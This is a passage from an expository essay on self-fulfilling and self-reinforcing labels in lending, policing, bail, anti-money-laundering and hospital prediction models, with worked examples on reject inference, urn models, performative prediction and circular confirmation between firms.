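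Suppose 5,000 people who recently moved to a country apply to a lender, and 90% of them would repay. The lender's model estimates their chance of repaying at 60%, because the few newcomers it was trained on borrowed just before a recession. The lender refuses anyone below 75%, so it refuses all 5,000, including the 4,500 who would have repaid. When it retrains the model a year later, the estimate is still 60%, because it made no loans to newcomers and so has no new outcomes for them.

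The lender's usual accuracy tests would not reveal the mistake, because they use accepted customers too. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated a lender that keeps retraining its model on the people it accepts. The default rate among applicants the model ranked safest was about 1.4% when estimated from past customers, but 21% in a sample of everyone who applied.

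### Filling the gap with the model's own guesses

Many lenders respond with reject inference, which means assigning made-up outcomes to refused applicants and adding these applicants to the training data. The crudest version records every refused applicant as a defaulter. In hard cutoff augmentation, a model trained on accepted customers scores the refused ones, and the lender records a default for anyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold. In parceling, the lender sorts refused applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band. It can raise that rate if it thinks refused applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score.

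With a hard cutoff at 75%, the lender in the example would record all 5,000 newcomers as defaulters, and 4,500 of those records would be false. Parceling at the model's estimate would record 2,000 defaults when the true number is 500. The next model then trains on thousands of cases that look like repayment records but contain only the old model's predictions. This is pseudo-labelling again, except that nobody can label a sample by hand.

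Researchers disagree about whether reject inference helps at all. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, describes one group that attributes any benefit to chance and another that reports moderate gains. One problem is that most studies tested their methods on accepted customers. Kozodoi and colleagues could run a better test because Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random.

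On those loans, a model that ignored refused applicants had a bad-loan rate of 23.9% among the people it ranked safest. Recording every refused applicant as a defaulter raised the rate to 31.4%. A hard cutoff raised it slightly, to 24.6%, and parceling left it almost unchanged. The researchers' own method, which labels only a small, carefully chosen set of refused applicants, lowered it to 22.1%. They call the potential of reject inference "modest". They estimate that the better labels add about $3 of profit per loan, and that a more realistic forecast of the model's default rate, which helps the lender decide how many people to accept, adds about $29.

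Newer methods are also selective. Ribeiro and Raimundo (*Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, 2025) label only refused applicants who resemble accepted ones. This avoids the wildest guesses but does little for applicants like the newcomers if they don't resemble anyone the lender has accepted. Reweighting, which gives extra weight to accepted customers who resemble refused applicants, has the same weakness. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. They propose using cases that human experts decide consistently, which helps only if the experts are right when they agree.

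Bücker (2026) identifies a more basic obstacle in *The price of a weak shadow variable*. Statisticians can sometimes recover missing outcomes with a "shadow variable", a recorded fact that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on who got a loan. But a lender will use any fact that helps predict repayment, and a fact it has used cannot serve as a shadow variable. Bücker reanalyzed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger application, and found no usable shadow variable in either. If that is typical, lenders can't recover the missing outcomes through better analysis and have to collect some new ones.

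### Patrols that generate their own records

Deciding where to send police patrols also adds records, because officers find crimes where their department sends them. A predictive policing program then uses those records to decide where to send officers next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with an urn model, a standard device in probability theory.

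The urn holds balls of two colours, one for area A and one for area B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day a single officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the split tends to stay near where it began, whether or not the early records were fair.

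When the rates differ even slightly, all patrols eventually go to one area. Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance on a visit to B. If visits start out evenly split, B gains 11 records for every 10 in A. B then gets slightly more than half of the visits, so it gains more than 11 records for every 10 in A, and the process continues until A gets no patrols. The right split, in proportion to these rates, would give B about 52% of the visits.

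This theorem describes the very long run, and convergence is extremely slow when the crime rates are this close. On average, B's records grow roughly as the 1.1 power of A's, so if they start equal, B reaches 90% of patrols only after A's records have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. If B had twice A's crime rate, A's records would only need to grow ninefold. Deleting old records speeds up the drift because each new record then counts for more.

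Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with this deletion on drug crime data from Oakland, California, which Lum and Isaac had assembled for an earlier study. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Estimates based on public-health data put their actual drug incidents at 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved toward sending every patrol there. The same happened when the second area was replaced by one with only 7 recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 actual incidents a day.

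Crimes that residents report make a large difference because they are recorded no matter where police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the first Oakland area about 60% of patrols, only 3 percentage points too many. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crimes at the true rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work with simulated crime in Bogotá, in which models trained on victims' reports predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims report less.

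Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how heavily the police patrol the area. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the program drops 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. Crimes in both areas then count at the same rate, since 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9 are both 9%. The method needs no access to the program's internals. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, the predictions varied wildly from run to run before the correction and fluctuated around the correct split after it. The method can't help an area that gets no patrols, because there are no records to keep. The researchers warn that it may also fail if officers don't find crime at the true rate.

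It is less clear how much of this happens in real cities. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found feedback in both predictive policing and the older practice of sending officers to past hot spots. Predictive policing was more accurate and less biased over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's records.

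*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a Los Angeles field experiment in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. According to Semsar and colleagues, the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The experiment did not examine the urn model's prediction that patrols become more concentrated over long use.

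### The same person, assessed again and again

Laufer's *Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Risk Assessments* models a single defendant's successive risk assessments as draws from an urn. Courts may score the same person at bail, sentencing and parole, and most scoring tools count criminal history, which earlier scores may have helped to create. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and drawing blue means a high-risk rating. After each draw, the ball goes back with k more of the same colour, so k represents how strongly one assessment affects later ones.

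Everyone therefore starts with a 50% chance of a high-risk rating. If k is 10, a person rated high-risk the first time has an 11 in 12 chance of being rated high-risk the next time, while a person rated low-risk has a 1 in 12 chance. The gap between these two probabilities is R, the measure of self-reinforcement, which is 83 percentage points in this case. If k is 0.1, R is about 5 points. In Laufer's simulations of 30 identical people, most ended up near one extreme or the other after 15 assessments when k was 10, but they stayed near the middle when k was 0.1.

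Laufer criticizes validation studies, which typically score people once and count arrests over the next year or two. A tool could pass such a study and still lead to increasingly different outcomes for similar people over a lifetime. The paper calls its results "purely theoretical". Whether they apply to a real court depends on the value of k, which the model does not estimate for any court.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

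Complete records wouldn't solve the problem in criminal justice, because courts and police mostly record arrests but want to predict offending. An arrest is a proxy for an offense, and when the proxy misses offenses more often for some people than for others, the result is label bias. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as a separate problem from selective labels, though the two often occur together. Re-arrest, for example, is a doubtful measure of reoffending and can be observed only for defendants whom a judge released.

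Suppose 10% of residents in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence in a given year. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first and 20% in the second, so the arrest rates are 4% and 2%. A model trained on arrests will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it will look accurate when tested against later arrests. Including neighbourhood as an input makes the model better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting offending. For this reason, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a risk model should use all available data.

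Patrols can widen the gap because officers sent to a predicted hot spot may make additional "opportunist" arrests there, as *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) notes. Fixing this requires a measure of offending that doesn't depend on the police, such as the health data behind the Oakland estimates.

### Low scores that nobody checks

A score that is too low can also keep anyone from finding the evidence against it. The brokerage Merrill Lynch has to report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury, and it relied on software run by its parent, Bank of America, to find them. The software gathered alerts into groups and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more. A lower score could still rise if related alerts came in, but after 13 months the group's old alerts "retired" without being investigated.

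The details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated*, issued on June 29, 2026. The cases the firm investigated would have given it no sign that it was missing anything, but it also regularly sampled groups below the cutoff. From at least April 2020, the samples indicated that investigating some of these groups would often lead to a report, in some instances more often than investigating groups above the cutoff.

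The firm did not lower the cutoff until December 2023. According to the order, the reports it failed to file concerned hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions. Merrill agreed to pay $7.5 million without admitting the findings.

The order doesn't establish that one low score made the next more likely, so this may not be a self-reinforcing label in the strict sense. A suspicious activity report is also only a proxy for crime. But the case shows that sampling below the cutoff can reveal errors that the ordinary caseload could not, and that a firm can have that evidence for years without using it.

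### Approving some people at random

The lender with the 5,000 newcomers can do what Stripe did with suspicious payments and approve a random 2% of them, which is 100 loans. If 90 of the borrowers repay, the standard error of that estimate (its typical chance error) is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The true repayment rate is then very probably between 84% and 96%. That is far above the model's estimate of 60% and above the 75% cutoff, so 100 loans are enough to expose the mistake. When the lender retrains the model, it should count each of these loans 50 times, because each represents 50 applicants. Small mistakes take many more loans to find. It would take about 1,800 loans to show that a group with a 77% repayment rate belongs above the cutoff.

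The trial leads to about 10 defaults in this case. It would have led to about 40 if the model had been right, so trials lose the lender the most money when they turn out to have been unnecessary. In practice, 66% of Monedo's random loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it approved in the normal way. Elsewhere in their paper, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and recovery of half the money owed after a default. On those figures, the additional bad loans would cost about $59 per trial loan, or roughly $117,000 in all.

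Loan applicants also bear some of the harm. A borrower who can't repay may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record, and the lender made that loan expecting a good chance of default. About 4,400 newcomers who would have repaid remain without a loan until the trial ends.

Researchers have looked for cheaper designs. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) proposes approving some applicants below the cutoff but none below a second, lower limit. It also considers offering very small loans or cards with low limits, so that the lender loses less if a borrower defaults. Small loans are weaker tests, since someone who repays one may still default on a large loan, and the model's errors take longer to correct. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) compares random approvals with two alternatives, one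 that favours applicants with a higher predicted chance of repaying and one that tests only people whose range of uncertainty includes the cutoff.

All of these savings depend on the model whose judgment is in question. If the lower limit is 65%, no newcomer gets a trial loan. If the model's 60% estimate for newcomers comes with high confidence, testing only the uncertain cases excludes them too. A lender that wants to find the mistakes its model makes with high confidence has to approve at least a few people whom the model rates as clearly bad risks.

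Overriding labels at random is tolerable when the main loss is money. It is much harder to defend for bail, because releasing a random share of the defendants whom a judge considers dangerous could get somebody killed. Detaining people at random would be worse, since it would take away their liberty and reveal nothing about what they would have done if released. In medicine, a random audit usually means giving the definitive test to some patients whom the model rates as low-risk, which is acceptable if the test is safe and much less so if it is invasive. Investigating a random sample of low-scoring transactions takes staff time and intrudes somewhat on customers' privacy, but it seldom puts anyone in danger.

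When courts assign cases to judges at random, lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. Those defendants' later conduct provides some of the missing outcomes, but there is still no such evidence for defendants whom every judge would detain.

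## Labels that change the outcome they predict

A lender that approves some applicants at random learns only whether they repay at the interest rate it charges them, and a high rate can itself cause the default that a risk score predicted. The sociologist Robert Merton described the general pattern in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In its best-known example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton applied the term only to beliefs that are false at the start, as this rumour was.

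Predictions can also prevent the outcome they predict. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job centre that offers training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, those people find jobs sooner and the prediction looks wrong.

### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published a mathematical framework, performative prediction, that covers both cases. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, restate it before extending it. Its central object is the distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once that model is in use. Textbook machine learning assumes that D is the same for every model. The performative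 risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the error on a single case z.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from deploying it. An engineer who retrains a stable model on those data gets the same model, so there seems to be no reason to change it.

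But a stable model can still be a bad one, because this test compares models only on data that the current model helped produce. A lender, for example, compares the alternatives on borrowers who paid the rates its current model set, so it doesn't find out how they would have done at lower rates. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work with worst-case examples in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

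Retraining reaches a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough. Let ε be the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. Let b measure how quickly the slope of the error function can change, and γ how sharply the error curves upward around its minimum. The 2020 result is that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × b / γ < 1.

Without this condition, a stable model may not exist. Suppose a school helps a group of pupils only if their predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. Suppose also that all of them graduate with help and none do without it. If the model predicts 0%, the school helps, everyone graduates, and the retrained model predicts 100%. The school then stops helping, nobody graduates, and the next model predicts 0% again. Farina and Perdomo use the same arithmetic, without the school example, to show that retraining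 can alternate between two predictions forever.

### What retraining forgets and what it keeps

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what retraining converges to, including when the model's influence is strong. The simplest version needs one group of similar borrowers. A lender predicts that a share f of them will default and sets their interest rate accordingly. The share that actually defaults is s + βf. The stable signal, s, is the part of the default rate that doesn't depend on the prediction, and β is the strength of the model's influence. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the group's average outcome, so retraining gives

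f(next) = s + βf(now).

Predictions stop changing when f = s + βf, which means f = s/(1 − β). Subtracting this resting point from both sides of the update shows that the distance to it is multiplied by β in each round. If β is between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks to nothing. (For squared error on a single number, the 2020 condition reduces to the same requirement.)

Suppose s is 5% and the lender starts with a badly wrong prediction of 60%.

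| Rounds of retraining | Predicted default risk, β = 0.5 | Predicted default risk, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 35% | 59% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 58.1% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 57.3% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 53.5% |
| Long run | 10% | 50% |

In both columns the initial mistake eventually stops mattering, unlike in the urn models of policing, where early luck can permanently determine the result. A lender that began with a prediction of 5% would end up at the same 10% or 50%. With β at 0.9, though, retraining corrects the forecast but leaves most of the harm in place. The forecast of 50% is accurate because half of the borrowers now default, ten times as many as the stable signal alone would produce. The same formula gave the share of honest shops carrying a fraud flag in the earlier example, with s replaced by 0.02 and β replaced by R, which was 0.58.

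The stable forecast is also the worst one by the framework's own measure, performative risk. If a default counts as 1 and a repayment as 0, the forecast of 50% has a performative risk of 0.25. A forecast of zero would lead to a default rate of 5% and a performative risk of 0.05. A forecast of 100% would have the same low risk, because 95% of borrowers would then default as predicted. Performative risk is low when outcomes are predictable, even if they are bad, so a lender that minimized it could drive nearly all of its borrowers into default.

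Hardt's own conclusion is more optimistic because it concerns rankings. If a click on a platform depends 90% on where the item appeared and 10% on its quality, repeated retraining will still end up ranking items by quality. In the lending example, groups with stable signals of 5% and 8% settle at 50% and 80%. The correct order is enough for a platform deciding which video to show first, but a lender that refuses everyone above 25% would wrongly refuse both groups.

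Regularization can lower the resting point. Engineers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, by adding a penalty for large values. Hardt uses it to weaken the loop. With a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the update becomes

f(next) = (s + βf(now)) / (1 + δ),

and predictions settle at s/(1 + δ − β). For positive feedback this converges whenever β is below 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty can control any strength of influence. If β and δ are both 0.9, the prediction settles at 5%. Borrowers then pay rates suited to a 5% risk, and 9.5% of them default. An auditor who checked only whether forecasts matched outcomes would prefer the unpenalized model, which is exactly right about its 50%.

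To choose that penalty, the lender needs to know β. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to find it, because each change in the prediction is β times the previous change. In the first column of the table, the prediction falls by 25 points and then by 12.5, so β is 0.5 and the stable signal is 35 − 0.5 × 60 = 5%. With a penalty, β is the ratio of the two changes multiplied by 1 + δ. The lender can then calculate where the predictions will settle without waiting for them to get there.

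The method is much less reliable with real loans when β is high. In the second column, the prediction falls by 1 point and then by 0.9. With 10,000 loans per round, chance would move each default rate by about half a point, so the lender would learn very little from the ratio. Drift in s would be a bigger problem. If a recession added two points to s before the second round, the prediction would fall by 1 point and then rise by 1.1. The lender would calculate a β of −1.1 and conclude that high risk scores prevent defaults.

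The effect of a high score may also vary from person to person. Suppose one group has a stable signal of 6% and a β of 0.2, while another, with less in savings, has a stable signal of 4% and a β of 0.8. The first group settles at 7.5% and the second at 20%, so even the ranking is wrong. Hardt derives this case too. The theorem also requires outcomes for every kind of borrower, and a lender that refuses everyone above a cutoff won't have outcomes for the people it refuses.

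Hardt calculates that when language models are trained on a mixture of human text and their own output, the gap between the model and human text closes faster if developers discard old training text. If 20% of the new text is human and developers discard everything older, the gap halves in about three rounds. If they keep all the old text, the total number of rounds eventually has to grow 32-fold each time the gap halves.

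All of this describes averages over many cases. A single borrower either defaults or doesn't, and retraining the lender's model doesn't remove a default from that borrower's file.

### Credit downgrades caused by exchange rates

*Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* (Garmaise and Natividad, 2017) isolates the effect of a bad credit rating by studying borrowers in Peru who received one for no good reason. Banks there rate each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) and report the ratings to a central registry. If banks rate the same borrower differently, they are all supposed to adopt the worst rating given by any bank that holds at least 20% of the borrower's debt.

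Many Peruvians borrowed in both soles and US dollars. Suppose two people each have a delinquent loan that makes up 19% of their debts. The first owes that loan in dollars and everything else in soles, and the second has the reverse. When the dollar rises, the first person's bad loan crosses the 20% threshold and the other banks have to downgrade that person, even though neither borrower has done anything differently. The second person's rating stays the same.

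Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers just above and just below the line, using monthly records from 2001 to 2011 for about 55,000 people. The two groups did not differ detectably on any of 11 characteristics, including total debt and the number of banks they used. Two months later, the downgrade had worsened average ratings by only 0.09 of a class. The effect was statistically detectable for only five months, and there was no sign of it by the second year.

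The effect on borrowing appeared only after that. Among people who stayed with the banks, those just above the line had about the same loan balances as the others after one year. Their balances were more than 30% lower by the second year, though the margin of error is wide (roughly 11% to 48%), and more than 35% lower by the third. People just above the line were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to have left the consumer loan market altogether within three years. The overall rate was 15%.

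These borrowers had tried to improve their position. Among those with a loan in court collection, the ones above the line were 12 percentage points more likely to pay off at least one such loan within a year. Even so, by the third year people above the line were 2.7 percentage points more likely to have had a debt in court collection, against an average of 13%. That last estimate is only borderline significant, but it comes closest to showing a self-fulfilling label, because a bad rating is meant to predict severe delinquency.

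The banks had enough information to work out that the downgrade was bad luck. Peruvian rules made low-rated loans more expensive to hold, but that cost had disappeared by the time lending fell. Garmaise and Natividad therefore attribute the fall to the credit history, which banks could still see. They can't tell whether banks offered less credit or borrowers only expected them to. Everyone in the sample already had a risky loan and several lenders, so the results may not apply to someone with a clean record.

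The paper also looks at people whose banks had all put them in the worst class. It attributes 25% to 65% of the later fall in their borrowing to the rating itself, depending on how long after the event it measures. The rest reflects whatever caused the default, such as illness or losing a job. Some evidence suggests that ratings also affect default. Public Citizen's *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate* describes research by Purnanandam and Wirth on an online lending marketplace, where a regulatory change in March 2020 altered borrowers' ratings but not their underlying records.

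### Clinical predictions that become medical records

Hospital models' errors can enter their training data more directly. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die. The doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the next version of the model trains on data that counts the prediction as correct. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this with real intensive-care records. When the simulated doctors followed every prediction, the false positive rate grew uncontrollably with each update.

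A follow-up by the same team, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), examined what reduces or worsens the damage. It used about 31,000 hospital records and a model that predicted death within 48 hours, which was updated every year up to 2019. In the worst case, every false positive became a recorded death. When tested against these corrupted records, a model could seem to hold steady or even improve while it got worse at predicting who would have died anyway.

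Setting the alarm threshold for the best initial score gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold, with a rate of 9%, scored slightly worse at first but better in the long run. Large neural networks deteriorated faster than simple models because they could memorize the false deaths, but regularization slowed this considerably. Hardt reaches a similar recommendation by a different argument.

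The worst case is too pessimistic because real doctors overrule models. Which errors the doctors caught also mattered. A model with a 10% false positive rate deteriorated more when the predicted outcome then occurred in every one of those false positives than a model with a 20% rate when half of its errors had no effect on the patient. Random correction by people removed some of the model's most confident mistakes, while a stricter threshold removed only borderline ones.

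The bad records were hard to find afterwards. On a credit-risk data set, none of the three methods the team tested identified them better than chance. The best remedy on the hospital data was the crude one of retraining the model without any of the patients it had flagged. Hospitals often test a new model in a "silent trial", in which doctors don't see its predictions. Such a trial can't reveal this problem because the predictions have no effect on patients.

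Models that help patients can damage the records too. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated hospitals that retrained a model, introduced one model after another, or ran two at once. HealthDay (2023) reports that they used data on 130,000 critical care admissions, and that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. (Specificity is the share of patients who are not going to die whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.)

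Successful treatment makes danger signs look harmless in the records, as with the medical models that Chislett and colleagues describe. Those records can then mislead the next model trained on them, even if it has a different purpose from the first. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes the study as covering both acute kidney injury and death, and successful warnings about one can distort the data for the other. In a statement from Mount Sinai, Vaid recommends that health systems keep track of which patients a prediction has affected. Without such a list, whoever trains the next model can't exclude those patients.

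### Accurate models that make patients worse off

Checking a model's accuracy after it goes into use may not reveal any of this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it.

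Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% with fast ones survived six months. Without radiotherapy, survival stays the same in the slow group but drops to 20% in the fast group. Medical researchers commonly judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the groups are the same size, an evaluator would see the AUC rise from 0.60 to 0.71 once the fast group stops receiving radiotherapy. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because its use has caused some of the deaths.

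A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would reveal the change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for the fast group and only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. But many hospitals would respond to poor calibration by retraining the model. The new model would correctly predict 20% survival for the fast group, and those patients would still go without treatment.

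The reverse mistake is also possible. If doctors give extra care to high-risk patients and it works, the AUC can fall, and the hospital might withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to some randomly chosen groups of doctors and comparing how all the patients fare. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so the exact rules may not hold in more complex cases. The radiotherapy example still shows that a good AUC doesn't rule out harm.

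Good performance on the people a firm already serves doesn't show that a model will work on others. In the worst case that Rodemann and colleagues analyse, those people fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population behaves contrary to them. The more a model changes people's behaviour, the weaker the guarantees about how well it will work on anyone it hasn't yet been used on.

### Several models acting on one population

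Most borrowers deal with several lenders, each with its own model. Suppose three lenders each have an influence of 0.3, so the default rate is

s + 0.3 × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃),

where the three f's are their predictions. A single lender with this influence would settle at 0.05/0.7, or about 7%. If all three retrain, their influences add up to 0.9 and they settle at 50%. None of them would look responsible if someone examined its model alone.

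Suppose one lender discovers the problem and cuts its prediction to 5%. The other two stay at 50%, so 36.5% of the borrowers still default. The corrected prediction looks far too low, and if the lender retrains its model, the prediction will climb back to 50%. One lender's correction lasts only if the others make it too, or if that lender stops learning from outcomes the others have influenced.

The two-round method for finding β also fails here. If all three lenders start at 60% and retrain together, each sees its predictions fall by 1 point and then by 0.9, and concludes that its own influence is 0.9.

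Narang and colleagues introduced the general version, multiplayer performative prediction, in 2023. In a stable combination of models, no firm can reduce its own error by changing its model while the others keep theirs. Each firm has its own value of εb/γ, where ε now measures how strongly all the firms' models affect that firm's data. Narang and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable combination if the square root of the sum of the squares of these values is below 1. If every firm's value is 0.5, three firms meet the condition (0.87) but four do not (1.0).

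Farina and Perdomo removed this limit in a paper first posted in February 2026. They require only that each firm use a "no-regret" learning method, one whose average error over time is hardly worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Common methods such as gradient descent qualify under standard conditions. The stable solution is to pick one moment at random from the whole history of the firms' models and have every firm use its model from that moment. This works for any number of firms, however strongly they influence the population.

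The result explains why such systems often don't spiral out of control. It is much less reassuring for borrowers, because the three lenders at 50% are also in a stable state. Farina and Perdomo leave open when stable solutions are also optimal, and even an optimal solution minimizes the lenders' errors, not the number of people who default.

### If the label came true, was it wrong?

A lender accused of causing a default can argue that the label was correct, because the borrower defaulted as predicted, and that there is therefore nothing to put right.

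This defence works only if the outcome that occurred is the one the label predicted, and often it isn't. For example, a second payment firm's refusal of Joan Petrie is no evidence of fraud. Debts in court collection, as in Peru, are real outcomes, so the defence meets this condition there.

The label also has to make a claim that the outcome can confirm. "This borrower has a 50% risk of default" is incomplete without an interest rate. It may be true at the rate the label leads to, but the lender needs to know the risk at each rate to decide which one to offer. If the risk is 5% at the low rate, a default at the high rate does not show that the borrower was a bad risk when the lender made the decision.

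The defence also assumes that the default would have happened anyway, and how often that's true depends on the size of the effect. If 50% of borrowers default at the high interest rate and 5% would have at the low one, the high rate caused at least nine in ten of the defaults. In Peru, the extra 2.7 percentage points on a base of about 13% suggest that the downgrade caused roughly one in six of the court-collected debts among the people who received it, and that most of those debts would have existed without it. Nobody can tell from a single file whether the label caused the default, so the effect has to be estimated by comparing groups that were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their risk.

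Sometimes a policy makes that comparison impossible. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is under 10%. Patients who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, and fewer of them survive once they are denied ECMO. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of them, the hospital wouldn't notice, because it no longer uses ECMO on anyone in that group. Their deaths make the predictions accurate but aren't evidence that ECMO would have failed.

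*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that an earlier prediction influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This approach leaves less data to learn from, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show. It also requires hospitals to record which predictions doctors saw.

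Finally, a correct label can still leave harm to put right, contrary to the defence. The radiotherapy patients lost months of life because of a model whose AUC was rising. They needed treatment, and a more accurate forecast would not have helped them. Still, the defence is partly right about the present. If a year without credit has left Petrie unable to deliver, a new label can fairly warn customers who pay in advance. But the new label is not evidence that the original fraud flag was sound, and the payment firm should not count her late deliveries as a successful prediction when it next trains its model.

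## Copied labels counted as independent confirmation

After the payment firm reports Joan Petrie, two other firms find her on the shared list and flag her too. A fourth firm, deciding whether to accept her, now sees flags from three companies. Two of those companies never examined her business, so the flags are weaker evidence than they appear. Counting copies of one judgment as independent judgments is called circular confirmation.

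If three firms independently investigate a shop and each find something wrong, the fourth firm should give their findings more weight than one firm's opinion. But firms that judge separately can still make the same mistake if they bought the same training data or designed their models the same way. One way to detect copying is to remove the first flag and have the other firms repeat their checks, since copied flags will disappear. A flag that remains may be correct or may come from a weakness the models share, and somebody has to investigate the shop to find out which.

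### What three flags are worth

Suppose one account in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud before any flags are 1 to 999. Each firm's model flags 80% of fraudulent accounts and 4% of legitimate ones, so a fraudulent account is 20 times as likely to be flagged. By Bayes' rule, each independent flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 20.

One flag gives odds of 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Three independent flags give 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 to 999, or about 89%. But if the second and third firms copied the first, their flags would follow from the first flag whether the account was guilty or not. The fourth firm should therefore multiply the odds by 1 for each copied flag, which leaves the probability at about 2%.

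In general, the multiplier for a second flag is

P(second flag | first flag, guilty) / P(second flag | first flag, innocent).

Many firms probably copy only some of the time. If each later firm copies the first firm's flag in a share c of cases and makes its own assessment in the rest, the multiplier is (c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.04(1 − c)).

| How often later firms copy (c) | Multiplier for each later flag | Probability of fraud after three flags |
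|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 89% |
| 10% of cases | 6.0 | 42% |
| 25% of cases | 3.0 | 16% |
| 50% of cases | 1.7 | 6% |
| Always | 1 | 2% |

Copying in even one case out of ten cuts the probability by more than half. Independent models rarely make the same mistake about an honest account, so at that copying rate nearly three-quarters of the second flags on honest accounts are copies. The fourth firm can't work out c from the flags alone, because the flags look the same in all five rows.

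### Information cascades and data incest

Economists study a related problem called an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described it in a 1992 paper on fads and customs, and Banerjee published a similar model the same year. In both models, people decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them.

Suppose analysts take turns reviewing an account that is equally likely to be honest or fraudulent, and each one's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. If the first two say "fraud", a third whose own evidence suggests honesty should still say "fraud", because the evidence is two to one against the account. Everyone after that is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third starts afresh. An honest account therefore ends up with a permanent verdict of fraud with probability

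0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%,

no matter how many analysts review it. If they had pooled their private evidence, a hundred of them would almost never be wrong.

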